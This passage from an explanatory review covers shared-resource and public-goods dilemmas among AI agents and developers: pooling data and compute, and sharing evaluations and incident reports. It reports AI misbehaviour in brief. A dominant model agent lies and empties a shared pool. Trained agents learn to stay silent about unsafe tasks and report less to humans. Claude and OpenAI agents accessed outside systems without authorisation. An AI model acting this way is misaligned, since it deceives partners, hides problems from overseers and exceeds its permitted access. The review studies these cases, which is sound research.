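| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |
| Selfish, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Selfish, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 | – |

At the highest demand level, the reserve was nearly empty at some point in 29 of the 30 low-effort runs. The agents bore the cost themselves, since they made at least 93 per cent of their grid purchases in the second half of the run.

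Selfishness alone doesn't explain this result, because households that cared only about their own service would have kept the reserve healthy if they had given next round's service 95 per cent of the weight of this round's (a discount factor of 0.95). The models behaved more like households with a discount factor of 0.90 to 0.92. In this game, unlike the investment game, more foresight by every agent would have brought the group closer to its best outcome.

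Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not claim that the models contain such a discount factor. Poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve renews itself, or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. More reasoning cut Gemini's shortfall by more than three quarters but made no significant difference to GPT's or Grok's.

The selfish benchmark is approximate because it considers only households that contribute, cut back and draw in fixed proportions. Each cell for the models is based on ten runs with a single prompt, and two of the three models are the small versions in their families. The paper suggests that agents sharing computing capacity could face the same problem, but it tests only this stylised reserve.

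### Bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave four agents a pool of $120, from which each could take up to $30 a round in steps of $3. Whatever they left doubled, up to $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. An agent's payoff for the round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained. Taking $3 therefore raises an agent's payoff by 1 but lowers every agent's payoff, including its own, by 0.75. Within a round, these are the incentives of a linear public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 3.

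In one version, all agents had equal powers. In another, one agent was a "boss" who moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. In a third, a "king" also moved last but could take everything left. In the final version, the king told the others how large the pool was before they chose, and could lie. Each figure below is the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal powers | Boss | King | King who can lie |
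|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models Borah tested, survival was 35 per cent lower with a boss than when agents had equal powers, 73 per cent lower with a king, and 87 per cent lower with a king who could lie. The more of the remaining pool the dominant agent took, the sooner the pool collapsed.

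A king that empties the pool early harms itself as well as the others. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 20 and the pool returns to $120, so it can earn 20 again in the next round. If it takes the whole $75, it earns 25 once and nothing afterwards. So if the others keep taking $15, taking everything makes sense only in the last round. In the surviving runs that Borah shows in detail, GPT-4o and o3 waited until then. GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent of what was left, and its pools collapsed within a round or two.

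The models could do the necessary arithmetic when Borah asked for it separately. On 50 questions comparing an immediate grab with sustainable use, the six models in the table chose correctly 92 to 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini also answered every question about its sustainable share correctly. An agent can thus answer questions about the future correctly but still ignore the future when it acts, so testing its foresight separately may not predict its behaviour in a game.

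A group can preserve the pool and still earn less than it could have. Under the payoff formula, a group earns the most when nobody takes anything, for a total of 1,440 over 12 rounds. With equal powers, GPT-5's groups preserved the pool in every run but earned only 925, and GPT-4o's earned 1,052.

All these results come from groups of four copies of the same model, which couldn't talk to or punish each other. Borah also set the models to choose their most probable words, so five runs show only a small part of how each model might behave.

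### Returning an overuser's catch

Piatti and colleagues had already tested how one greedy agent affects a cooperative group. They let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less without using sanctions.

In *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026), a greedy outsider did more damage, driving the fish stock to zero within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not prevent this. The paper then added a formal rule. If a majority voted against an agent, its catch went straight back into the pool. The paper reports that this rule improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs. Expelling the outsider or returning its catch later worked less well.

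GovSim's growth rule suggests why it matters how quickly an excess catch is returned. If an outsider takes 50 tons from a full 100-ton lake and four others take 10 each, the remaining 10 tons grow to 20 by the next month. Returning the 50 tons at once leaves 60 tons to breed, and the lake is full again the next month. Returning them a month late brings the lake to only 70 tons, because the missing fish had no chance to breed. If the four expel the outsider instead, they have to stop fishing for two months and cut back in a third before the lake recovers.

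Restitution also takes away the profit from overuse in the same round, so the stock can recover even if the outsider doesn't foresee its partners' reactions or learn from them. However, the rule works only if a majority is willing to use it. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone.

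## Pooling compute and training data

The stock in the shared fishery renewed itself, but organisations that want to share training data or computing power have to fill the pool first. Each contributor pays for something everyone can use, so the group may end up with too little. If the pool has limited capacity, too many users may also try to use it at once and get in each other's way.

Pooling training data mostly raises the problem of under-provision, because one party can train on an example without using it up. Pooling compute raises that problem when somebody has to buy the servers, and the problem of overuse once they are running, because a processor busy with one job can't start another.

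### Why only one party supplies data

In federated learning, several parties train a shared model, each computing on its own data. Each party sends its model updates to a central server, which combines them and returns the result. Hospitals and banks can therefore learn from each other's records without handing them over. Every party usually receives the same model, however little it contributed.

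Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, prove that this arrangement leads to what they call catastrophic free-riding. In their model, all examples are equally useful, each further example improves accuracy by less than the one before, and each party has a fixed cost per example:

payoff = accuracy from everyone's data − cost per example × own examples

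A party working alone collects data until one more example would cost more than the extra accuracy is worth, so parties with cheaper data collect more. In a pool, other parties' examples improve a party's model just as much as its own, so the model's accuracy depends on the total. Each party will pay for more data only until the total reaches a certain size, and that size is largest for the party with the lowest costs. Once that party has supplied the amount it would have collected alone, the pool is already larger than any other party would pay to make it, so the others supply nothing.

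The following example uses the paper's simplified accuracy curve, in which m examples give an accuracy of 95 − 200/√m per cent. Costs are in percentage points of accuracy, so for party A, 1,000 examples cost as much as 0.8 points are worth.

| Party | Cost of 1,000 examples | Examples collected alone | Accuracy alone | Examples given to the pool | Accuracy with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
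| A | 0.8 | 2,500 | 91% | 2,500 | 91% |
| B | 6.4 | 625 | 87% | 0 | 91% |
| C | 12.5 | 400 | 85% | 0 | 91% |

Pooling reduces the data collected from 3,525 examples to 2,500. The best total for the group is about 5,200, since each example benefits all three parties, but A collects too little because it counts only its own benefit. B and C could correct this by paying A to collect more. A should still collect all the data, since its data is cheapest.

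The parties get most of the possible gain despite the free riding, so their loss is smaller than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Their payoffs add up to 252 when they work alone and 271 with the pool, and the highest possible total is about 272.5. The damage is greater when a problem is too large for any party to tackle alone. Nobody then supplies the first examples, and the pool stays empty even if the parties could easily have done the work together.

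The parties compensate for each other's contributions more strongly than Leimar and McNamara's investors, who made up a third of a partner's cut. If B gave A 625 examples, A would collect 625 fewer. A party that anticipated this could exploit it. If B's cost were 1.0 instead of 6.4 and A could commit to supplying nothing, B would collect about 2,150 examples, and A would get a model with 90.7 per cent accuracy without collecting any data. That is better for A than the 89 it gets by collecting 2,500 examples itself, but the pool shrinks. A party that overlooks its partners' responses keeps supplying data, which is better for the pool.

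### Giving better models to larger contributors

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called accuracy shaping, which makes the quality of the model a party receives depend on how much data it contributes. A party that contributes no more than it would have collected alone receives a model only as good as its own data could produce. Each additional example then improves that model by slightly more than enough to justify collecting the example, until the party receives the full model. Because contributing has an immediate benefit, even an immediate-reward learner could learn to contribute without considering how others will react.

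This remedy can lead to over-provision. If all three parties in the example had A's cost, each would supply about 5,600 examples, for a total of 16,700. The best total for them would still be 5,200. Accuracy would rise to 93.5 per cent, but each party would earn 89, exactly what it would earn alone. Together they would earn 267, less than the 271 they would earn if one of them collected 2,500 examples and the others free rode.

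Karimireddy and colleagues accept this because they want to maximise the data collected, which benefits the people who use the model. In their example of a law that makes self-driving car companies share data, those people are passengers and pedestrians. Whether the extra data is worth its cost depends on how much passengers and pedestrians gain, which the parties' payoffs do not include.

The organiser also has to know each party's costs. For cases where it doesn't, the paper proposes a version that encourages parties to report them honestly, at some expense to the organiser. Parties might also submit fake examples to earn a better model, so the organiser would need a way to check the data.

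### Punishment between organisations

Organisations that update a shared model every week or month can also reward each other's contributions by continuing to contribute. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Chen, 2021) models this as a repeated game in which each organisation decides every round how much of its data to use. Each organisation pays for its computation and loses money when the shared model is inaccurate, and some value accuracy more than others.

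The paper's main simulation has 100 organisations with 10,000 examples each, and the value they place on accuracy ranges from 1 to 100. In the one-shot equilibrium, the paper's formulas imply that the 50 organisations that value accuracy most use all their data, one uses about half, and 49 use none. Together they use about 505,000 of the million examples, but the group would do best if they used them all.

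In the proposed agreement, most of the former free riders also contribute. If any organisation contributes less than agreed, all of them return permanently to the one-shot equilibrium. In a single round, an organisation would compensate by using less data if its partners used more. The threat of punishment makes the partners' response reciprocal, because they would contribute less if the organisation did.

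Whether the agreement holds depends on the organisations that care least about accuracy. The lowest-ranked one contributes nothing even under the agreement. The second-lowest sets the limit for everyone else, and its costs per round show why. They are given here in ten-thousandths of a yuan, without the costs it pays whatever it does:

| Situation | Cost per round |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps to the agreement | 3.83 |
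| It withholds its data while the others contribute | 2.86 |
| The agreement has collapsed | 3.98 |

Withholding its data raises this organisation's payoff by 0.97 once and lowers it by 0.15 in every later round. It therefore prefers to keep contributing all its data only if its discount factor is at least about 0.87, which matches Zhang and colleagues' threshold. Above this level, the former free riders who joined the agreement use all their data, and the total is 1.96 times that of the one-shot equilibrium. The agreement can still work with less patient organisations if they contribute only part of their data. At a discount factor of 0.8, it raised the total by up to 82 per cent across the group sizes tested.

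These costs are so small that the model is hard to apply to real organisations. Training on all 10,000 examples costs about a ten-thousandth of a yuan, and no bank would break an agreement to save that. An organisation is more likely to hold back data because of privacy risks or because its partners are also competitors, and the model includes neither. Punishment also requires the server to verify and announce how much data everyone used.

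### Joining, leaving and gaming the score

In a third model, from *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* (Yi, Niu and Wei, 2025), the parties decide whether to take part at all. The model assumes that contributing costs nothing, but that the shared model may suit some parties poorly because their data differs from the rest. A party that stays out trains its own model and can't use the shared one, so it can't free ride.

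After each round, the server announces how many parties joined and the average of their data. Each party then switches its choice if it would have done better with the other one. This rule is short-sighted, yet if at least one party joins at the start, participation settles at the one-shot equilibrium or within one party of it. Under the paper's assumptions, which include evenly spaced differences between the parties' data, that equilibrium is also best for the group.

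The exception is when no party joins at the start. The first party to join would gain nothing, because a shared model trained only on its own data is no better than its private one. Since parties switch only if they would have gained by switching, they all stay out permanently.

Suppose each party's loss from training alone is 7.9 and the averages of neighbouring parties' data are 3 apart. If one party in the middle joined, its loss would stay at 7.9 for that round. Its two nearest neighbours on each side would reciprocate by joining in the next round, and the first party's loss would then fall to 1.58. Joining first doesn't raise the party's loss, but a party that looks only at the current round still has no reason to do it. A reinforcement learner that sometimes tries actions at random would eventually join by accident, and doing so once could be enough to bring in the others.

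Parties can also take part but contribute little of value. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the score that determines rewards from the model's real usefulness. For instance, a participant may tune its updates to a public test and earn a higher score without improving the model. The paper's "price of gaming" is the usefulness lost when some participants do this.

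One remedy is to mix public tests with private ones. If the public test counts for half of the score, a participant that raises its public result by 10 points without improving the model raises its overall score by only 5. This works only if participants can't find out how to target the private tests. Penalties also help, but severe ones may discourage harmless cooperation between participants.

Kim and colleagues also examine how one departure can lead to others. When a participant leaves, the shared model may become less useful to those who remain. Suppose participation would hold steady at 60 per cent, but each percentage point below that level in one round becomes two in the next. A drop to 59 per cent is then followed by 58, 56 and 52, until participation reaches a lower stable level. If each point below 60 became less than one in the next round, participation would recover. They suggest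 delaying the publication of scores and giving less weight to short-term changes in them, so that one bad round doesn't drive participants away.

### Who learns in these models

None of the parties in these four models learns by reinforcement. Karimireddy and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues calculate equilibria for parties that know their own costs and benefits. In Yi and colleagues' model, the parties calculate a response to the previous round, and in Kim and colleagues' model of departures, a fixed rule determines each round's participation from that of the round before. Reinforcement learning is used elsewhere in the field to design incentives, and Zhang and colleagues mention a mechanism that uses it to balance payments against training time.

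The models still suggest that, if every party receives the same trained model, immediate-reward learners should approach the same result as parties that calculate the equilibrium. In the three-party example, B and C lose by adding data whenever the pool contains more than 625 examples, while A gains until it reaches 2,500. The learners would supply only 48 per cent of the best total, but overlooking their partners' responses would not be the cause.

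Learners would find it harder to reach the punishment agreement, because a single exploratory lapse would end it permanently, as under grim trigger. They would also have few rounds to learn from. Bertrand and colleagues' deep Q-learners took about 6,000 training steps to settle on a cooperative rule. That would take 500 years if each step were a monthly update of a banking model, so organisations would have to train such learners in simulation first.

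### Congestion on shared servers

Sharing existing compute is a congestion problem, because each user makes it slower or less available for the others. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) analyses users who divide their jobs between fast and slow servers. Each user wants its own jobs to finish quickly, and a server's average response time is 1/(processing rate − load).

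Suppose a fast server can process 10 jobs a second and a slow one 5, and a very large number of small users send 5 jobs a second in total. If all the jobs go to the fast server, they take 0.2 seconds on average. A user who moved to the empty slow server would also wait 0.2 seconds, so nobody has a reason to move. But if users sent about 0.86 jobs a second to the slow server, the average time would fall to 0.183 seconds. Those who moved would wait longer, and everyone else would benefit.

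Using the slow server is therefore a kind of contribution, and selfish users provide too little of it. The paper proves that the resulting loss has no upper limit under some traffic conditions. The penalty it proposes for using overloaded servers changes each user's immediate incentive, much as accuracy shaping does for data. The users it models calculate their best choices instead of learning them.

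### Seven small language models and a limited resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents play a congestion game. The agents ran six different language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a device such as a car or a medical monitor. In each round, every agent either tried to use a shared resource or held back. The resource could serve one to six agents, depending on the experiment, and became overloaded if more tried.

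Each model used the number of agents that had tried to use the resource in each recent round to predict the number in the next. Software converted this prediction into a probability that the resource would have room. An agent's "disposition", a number between 0 and 1, then determined how far it followed the prediction or did the opposite. In some versions the disposition changed with experience, and in the most elaborate one the agents also formed groups with similar dispositions. Each version with different models ran for 500 rounds from each of 20 random starting points.

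The simplest version overloaded the resource least often when it could serve fewer than four agents, but the versions with different models and changing dispositions did best when it could serve four or more. The ranking reversed at a capacity of about half the population, and Johnson found the same reversal with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that sophistication helps when a resource is plentiful but does harm when it is scarce.

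He attributes this to agents forming blocs that act together, typically two blocs of three, with one agent on its own. A bloc of three overloads a resource that can serve only one or two agents, but not one that can serve three or more. Grouping still helped when the resource was scarce, because it prevented larger blocs. When the resource could serve two agents, grouping reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points.

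The scoring rule offers another explanation. If the resource had room for everyone who tried, those who tried gained a point and those who held back lost one. If it was overloaded, those who held back gained a point and those who tried lost one. The highest total score that seven agents can achieve under this rule is as follows:

| Capacity | Without an overload | With an overload |
|---|---|---|
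| 1 | −5 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 5 | 3 | −5 |
| 6 | 5 | −7 |

The agents score most when one too many of them tries to use the resource at capacities of one and two, and when they fill it exactly at capacities of four and above. The scoring therefore rewards overloads at roughly the same capacities where Johnson found them. At a capacity of one, the group-forming agents overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, and those that tended to follow their models' predictions won 84.2 per cent of the time. Most of those wins must have come from holding back while others caused an overload. Running a version with no points for holding back would help to show whether the blocs or the scoring caused the reversal.

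The comparison with the simplest version is also uneven. Its agents tried to use the resource with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, so they had information that the paper says the other agents lacked. With this rule, seven agents overload the resource about 26 per cent of the time if it can serve one agent, and about 34 per cent of the time if it can serve six. The more elaborate versions overloaded the one that can serve six much less often, but partly because they left some of it unused. In the group-forming version, an average of only three or four agents tried to use it.

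Johnson did not train the models' weights, so only the dispositions changed. Each model predicted total demand without considering how its own agent's choice might affect the others. The experiment therefore can't show whether trained agents would learn to anticipate their partners. Johnson reports that larger models also did worse than smaller ones when Dhwanil Mori and colleagues put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same game, but those models are now at least a year old.

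The game also doesn't test under-provision. In the linear game an agent always does better by giving less, but here it does best by holding back when the resource is crowded and using it when there is room. Holding back helps the others only when the resource would otherwise be overloaded and wastes capacity at other times, so more restraint isn't always better for the group.

*Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines a case closer to a shared commons, in which language-model agents share limited computing power on the same local system. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to consider what would happen if everyone followed the same rule, as Kant-Q agents do. The results suggest that language models can reason this way and that doing so may be useful when they share resources. But the results depended on the wording of the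 instructions, and weaker models sometimes appeared to do better than stronger ones.

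## Pooling evaluations and incident reports

Any number of developers can read the same test results and incident reports without the congestion that occurs on shared servers, but it is difficult to get anyone to publish them. A developer that evaluates a model pays for the tests, and one that reports an incident may damage its own reputation, while its competitors read the findings for free.

Others may also respond differently to evaluations and incident reports. A published evaluation can spare others the same test, so they do less testing (a compensating response). An incident report might prompt others to report their own incidents, or it might lead them to reduce their effort.

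The closest experiments train agents to report problems within a team, not to share findings with rivals. The claims below about AI developers are therefore mostly inferences from mathematical models and from firms that share information about cyberattacks.

### Agents that learn to stay silent

In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) trained small neural networks with PPO in a one-step game. Several agents witness each task, and a report from any one of them stops it. The whole team earns a reward for every completed task, safe or unsafe, so an agent that reports a task loses that reward for itself and its teammates. Agents that stay silent about unsafe tasks risk a fine from random audits.

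Suppose four agents witness a task worth 1 to the team, and their expected fines for silence add up to 1.5. The team does better if all four report, earning 0, than if all four stay silent, earning −0.5. But if only one agent reports, the team loses the whole reward of 1 and saves just that agent's fine, about 0.38. When all four follow the same policy and act independently, training pushes them towards silence unless they already report more than about 28 per cent of the time.

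In the main comparison, the agents had learned to stay silent before the audits began. Putting witnesses of the same task in separate networks reduced unsafe completions by 34 percentage points compared with shuffled groups of the same sizes, but only 9 of 48 runs ended with fewer than 1 per cent of unsafe tasks completed and at least 90 per cent of legitimate ones. A single network shared by all agents met this standard in all 48 runs when one random draw decided for everyone, but never when the agents acted independently. Kant-Q similarly worked only when agents explored together.

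These agents share one reward, so none of them gains at another's expense by staying silent. Competing developers have that motive as well.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a similar decline among agents trained on collective rewards. The agents still recognised problems and refused to approve an unsafe product, but in two of three oversight scenarios they reported to humans less as training went on. This may be because training never rewarded them for telling anyone outside the group, though the experiments don't isolate the cause.

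### Why firms keep security problems to themselves

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, model firms that have agreed to tell one another about attacks and defences. In every round, each firm decides whether to disclose everything. If it does, the others can prevent similar attacks and choose better security measures. The disclosing firm has to pay staff to document what happened, and it may lose market value, partners and customers. It also gives up the chance that customers might switch to it from a rival that suffered the same attack.

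In the paper's simplest example, disclosure costs a firm L and gives each of the other firms a gain of G. A firm's payoff is therefore

payoff = G × (number of other firms that disclose) − L if the firm itself discloses

Suppose a firm that discloses its evaluations and incident reports loses L, and each other firm gains G. Concealing saves a firm L whatever the others do, so the only one-shot equilibrium is for nobody to disclose. With N firms, everyone would be better off under full disclosure than under none if G × (N − 1) is greater than L. This is the linear public goods game with disclosures as contributions. If there are five firms and G and L are both 1, each firm earns 3 when all disclose and nothing when none do, while a lone concealer earns 4. Learners that maximize immediate reward would therefore stop disclosing, just as they stop contributing in the public goods game.

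Firms may respond to one another's disclosures if they also choose how much to spend on security. Naghizadeh and Liu review two models of this response that reach opposite results. Lawrence Gordon and colleagues assumed in 2003 that a partner's information replaces some of a firm's own security spending. Compulsory sharing then reduces spending, but it can still raise social welfare. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose assumed in 2005 that sharing can increase customers' confidence in a firm. If this effect is large enough, a firm that shares or spends more can lead its competitor to do the same. Naghizadeh and Liu hold security spending fixed to exclude both effects.

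### Assessing past disclosures

Repeated play can support sharing if firms can find out who has withheld information, but nobody can directly check whether a firm has disclosed everything. Naghizadeh and Liu therefore add a monitor, such as a government body or research group, that examines each firm's visible security and publishes a verdict. It detects concealment with probability α and wrongly accuses an honest firm with probability ε.

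Suppose the five firms agree to share until any firm is accused of concealing, and then to stop permanently. With a perfect monitor, a concealing firm gains 1 once and loses 3 in every later round, so the agreement holds at any discount factor above 0.25. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of concealers and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest firms, the threshold rises only to 0.35. However, even when every firm is honest, this monitor wrongly accuses at least one in 23 per cent of rounds, so sharing soon ends. At a discount factor of 0.9, each firm's average payoff falls from 3 to about 1.

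Naghizadeh and Liu avoid this waste by punishing only the suspect. In their two-firm version, an accusation against one firm lowers the present value of its future payoffs by L/(α − ε) and raises its partner's by the same amount, for example by excusing the partner from some disclosures. With the monitor just described, the penalty is 1.18 times L. If the monitor catches only 60 per cent of concealers, the penalty has to be 1.82 times L. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sufficiently patient firms can come close to full disclosure, but they don't calculate how patient the firms must be for a given monitor accuracy.

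Three or more firms can manage without a public monitor. Each forms its own opinion of the others and announces it. Under the agreement, a firm's announcement affects only how the other firms are judged, so the firm gains nothing by lying. The arrangement is somewhat fragile because the firm gains nothing by being honest either.

A public rating would also help a learner. Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners could learn how a partner responds because they remembered its last action. Firms can't directly observe one another's disclosure decisions, but a rating would give them an imperfect record of those decisions to learn from.

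### Shutting out firms that don't share

Firms can also make sharing immediately worthwhile by refusing to share with any firm that doesn't share in return. *A Coupling Approach to Analyzing Games with Dynamic Environments* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2022) analyses how firms learn under this rule. Each firm is linked to others that use similar technology, and two linked firms exchange threat intelligence only if both choose to share. A firm that shares pays a fixed cost and receives the intelligence of every linked firm that also shares, while a firm that doesn't share pays nothing and receives nothing.

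The value of the intelligence can depend on history. Firms may get better at using it with practice, while attackers may switch to methods that are harder to detect. The results hold as long as the value never falls below a certain minimum.

In the paper's simulation, ten firms form a ring, so each has two neighbours. Sharing costs 0.4, and a neighbour's intelligence is worth between about 0.4 and 0.5. One firm at a time reconsiders its choice, usually picking the action that pays more given what its neighbours are doing. It sometimes makes mistakes, but rarely when they would cost a lot. At a value of 0.45, the model's formula gives these probabilities:

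| Neighbours that share | Payoff from sharing | Chance that the firm shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.40 | 2% |
| One | 0.05 | 62% |
| Both | 0.50 | 99% |

In the simulation, sharing started when a firm shared by mistake, and then spread to its neighbours. The firms quickly reached full sharing and returned to it often. They considered only current payoffs and didn't need to anticipate how others would react, because the exchange rule made reciprocity part of the current payoff.

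The rule works this way only if a neighbour's intelligence is valuable enough. Everyone sharing is an equilibrium if that intelligence is always worth more than 0.2, half the cost of sharing in this ring. The proof that learners settle on sharing requires it to be worth more than 0.4, so that a single sharing neighbour covers the cost. Nobody sharing is also an equilibrium, and firms that never made mistakes could stay there permanently.

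Unlike a club, someone who publishes a report can't exclude firms in this way. But pooling doesn't always depend on exchange. When AI agents pooled information on a message board in July 2026, explicit reciprocal trade was "a very small minority" of the activity, according to a review quoted in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026).

All these models greatly simplify the firms' problem. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (Collins, Xu and Brown, 2024) surveys 80 papers and concludes that the field's game models largely leave out important kinds of uncertainty and that practitioners hardly use them.

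### A published evaluation

An invented example shows how published evaluations can produce a compensating response. Developers A and B build products on the same open-weight model, which anyone can download, and both want to know how it fails. Five successive tests are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 to each developer. Each test costs 5, so a developer working alone runs only the first three.

| Case | Tests run | Different tests | A's payoff | B's payoff |
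|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither publishes | 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| A runs three and publishes them | 3 | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| Best for the pair, with costs split equally | 4 | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Each waits for the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A publishes, the number of tests falls by half, but neither developer knows any less, since the compensating response mostly removes duplicate tests. The pair still runs one test too few, because a fourth would be worth 8 to them together but only 4 to whichever developer ran it.

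Now suppose both developers publish everything, with A running two tests and B one. If A drops a test, it saves 5 but loses a result worth 6, so an immediate-reward learner would go back to running two. But if B then ran the missing test, A would recover the result and be 5 better off than when it ran two tests. If A anticipated this, it would leave the test to B. If each developer waited for the other to run all the tests, neither would run any.

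A delay in B's reply therefore helps keep A testing. If B needs six months to run the missing test, a learner in A's position will probably have resumed its own testing before the result arrives. If B runs the test but keeps the result secret, A gains nothing from it and has no reason to cut back, however far ahead A plans. More harm is done when A can't verify the quality of B's test. If the test is superficial and A can't tell, both developers believe they have three sound results when they have only two, and neither sees a need to repeat the third.

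Many evaluations would save others less work than in this example. Competitors may learn little about their own models from a result about one developer's private model, but they can more easily use a test method or a finding about shared software.

### An incident report

One developer's incident report can lead others to report more or fewer of their own. Suppose each of five developers notices an incident in 60 per cent of quarters. As in the earlier example, a report costs its author 1 and is worth 1 to each of the other four. The others normally report half of their incidents, so developer A receives an average of 1.2 reports a quarter. If A reports an incident and the others then report all of theirs in the next quarter, A receives an average of 2.4 that quarter. At a discount factor of 0.9 per quarter, the extra 1.2 reports are worth 1.08 to A, slightly more than the 1 it spent on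 its own report.

But the others might fix the flaw that A reported and then search less carefully for similar ones. If they noticed only half as many incidents in the next quarter, A would receive 0.6 reports instead of 1.2. A would then lose 1.54 in total by reporting.

A would have trouble learning which response to expect. If investigations delayed the reciprocal reports by one more quarter, their value would fall to 0.97, less than the cost of A's report. An agent that remembered only the previous quarter would also credit the reports to the wrong decision.

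Secrecy makes the response even harder to detect, because A sees the others' reports but not the incidents they conceal. Even if the others ignore A's conduct, A receives two or more reports in 35 per cent of quarters by chance. If they respond fully, it still receives one or none in 18 per cent. For the difference in averages to reach two standard errors, a common rule of thumb, A would need about five quarters after reporting and five after staying silent. That would take two and a half years, and the others would have to behave the same way throughout.

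A count of reports can also mislead. In *Beyond Free Riding*, Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017) point out that firms can contribute large amounts of raw security data without doing the work that would make it useful. They propose scoring each item on whether it is correct, relevant, useful and new, partly by comparing it with a trusted reference set. In the five-developer example, if the extra 1.2 reports were padding, the others would appear to reciprocate, but A would gain nothing.

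A firm may still have a reason to share reports even if it gets none back. In the simulation model in *Shall we collaborate?* (Garrido-Pelaz, González-Manzano and Pastrana, 2016), an attack on one organisation also harms those that depend on its services, even if they have protected themselves against the same attack. An organisation that warns its suppliers therefore protects itself. AI developers might have a similar reason to warn the companies that host their models or supply their software.

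### What AI developers share

By September 2026, the largest AI developers had begun to cooperate on safety, mostly by choice. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes a more specific plan. The two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, under which neither would keep the other's data. The deal would explicitly make each company's access conditional on giving access in return. A competitor's test might also be more credible than a developer's own. But other developers would benefit only if the two companies published their findings.

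On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures mainly inform the company itself. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could compare findings at those meetings.

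Anthropic has publicly reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta have publicly disclosed testing incidents of their own.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, describes considerable gaps in legal duties to report incidents. When OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. A developer can therefore report an incident to a regulator without other developers learning from it.

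### Competition, reputation and law

Competing developers have a reason to keep such lessons to themselves, since a warning helps rivals avoid a damaging failure. Al-Ibrahim and colleagues observe that many organisations are reluctant to share first-hand threat intelligence and mostly gather less significant information from others.

However, competition can strengthen other safety incentives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its improvements. The analysis covers relatively minor errors and doesn't address disclosure. A firm that invests in safety to gain an advantage over its rivals has little reason to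 tell them what it learned.

Developers that care about their reputation may be more willing to disclose. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (2024), a reputation mechanism increased cooperation among deep Q-learners in a public goods game where private and group interests partly conflicted. Contributions in that game were simple and observable. Incident reports are more ambiguous, because a developer that publishes many may be unusually honest or unusually careless. In the five-developer example, a developer that reports every incident publishes twice as many reports as an equally careful one that conceals half. In stock-price studies reviewed by Naghizadeh and Liu, companies lost market value after announcing security breaches. An independent assessor could make honesty easier to recognise by checking for concealed incidents.

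Legal duties can reward disclosure or penalise silence whether or not competitors respond. Naghizadeh and Liu cite evidence that identity theft fell after American states introduced breach disclosure laws. They also review a model by Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme in which compulsory reporting to an authority, backed by audits and sanctions, raises social welfare only under certain conditions, including strong dependence between firms and low disclosure costs.

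GovAI recommends that developers report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. More frequent reports would give developers more chances to learn how others respond. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, which would make the quality of reports easier to judge, and a duty to share lessons, which would bring the findings to other developers.

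GovAI also recommends testing safe harbours, which would encourage early and candid reporting. If a safe harbour halved a developer's loss from each report in the five-developer example, reporting would be a net gain even if the other developers took two years to report in return.

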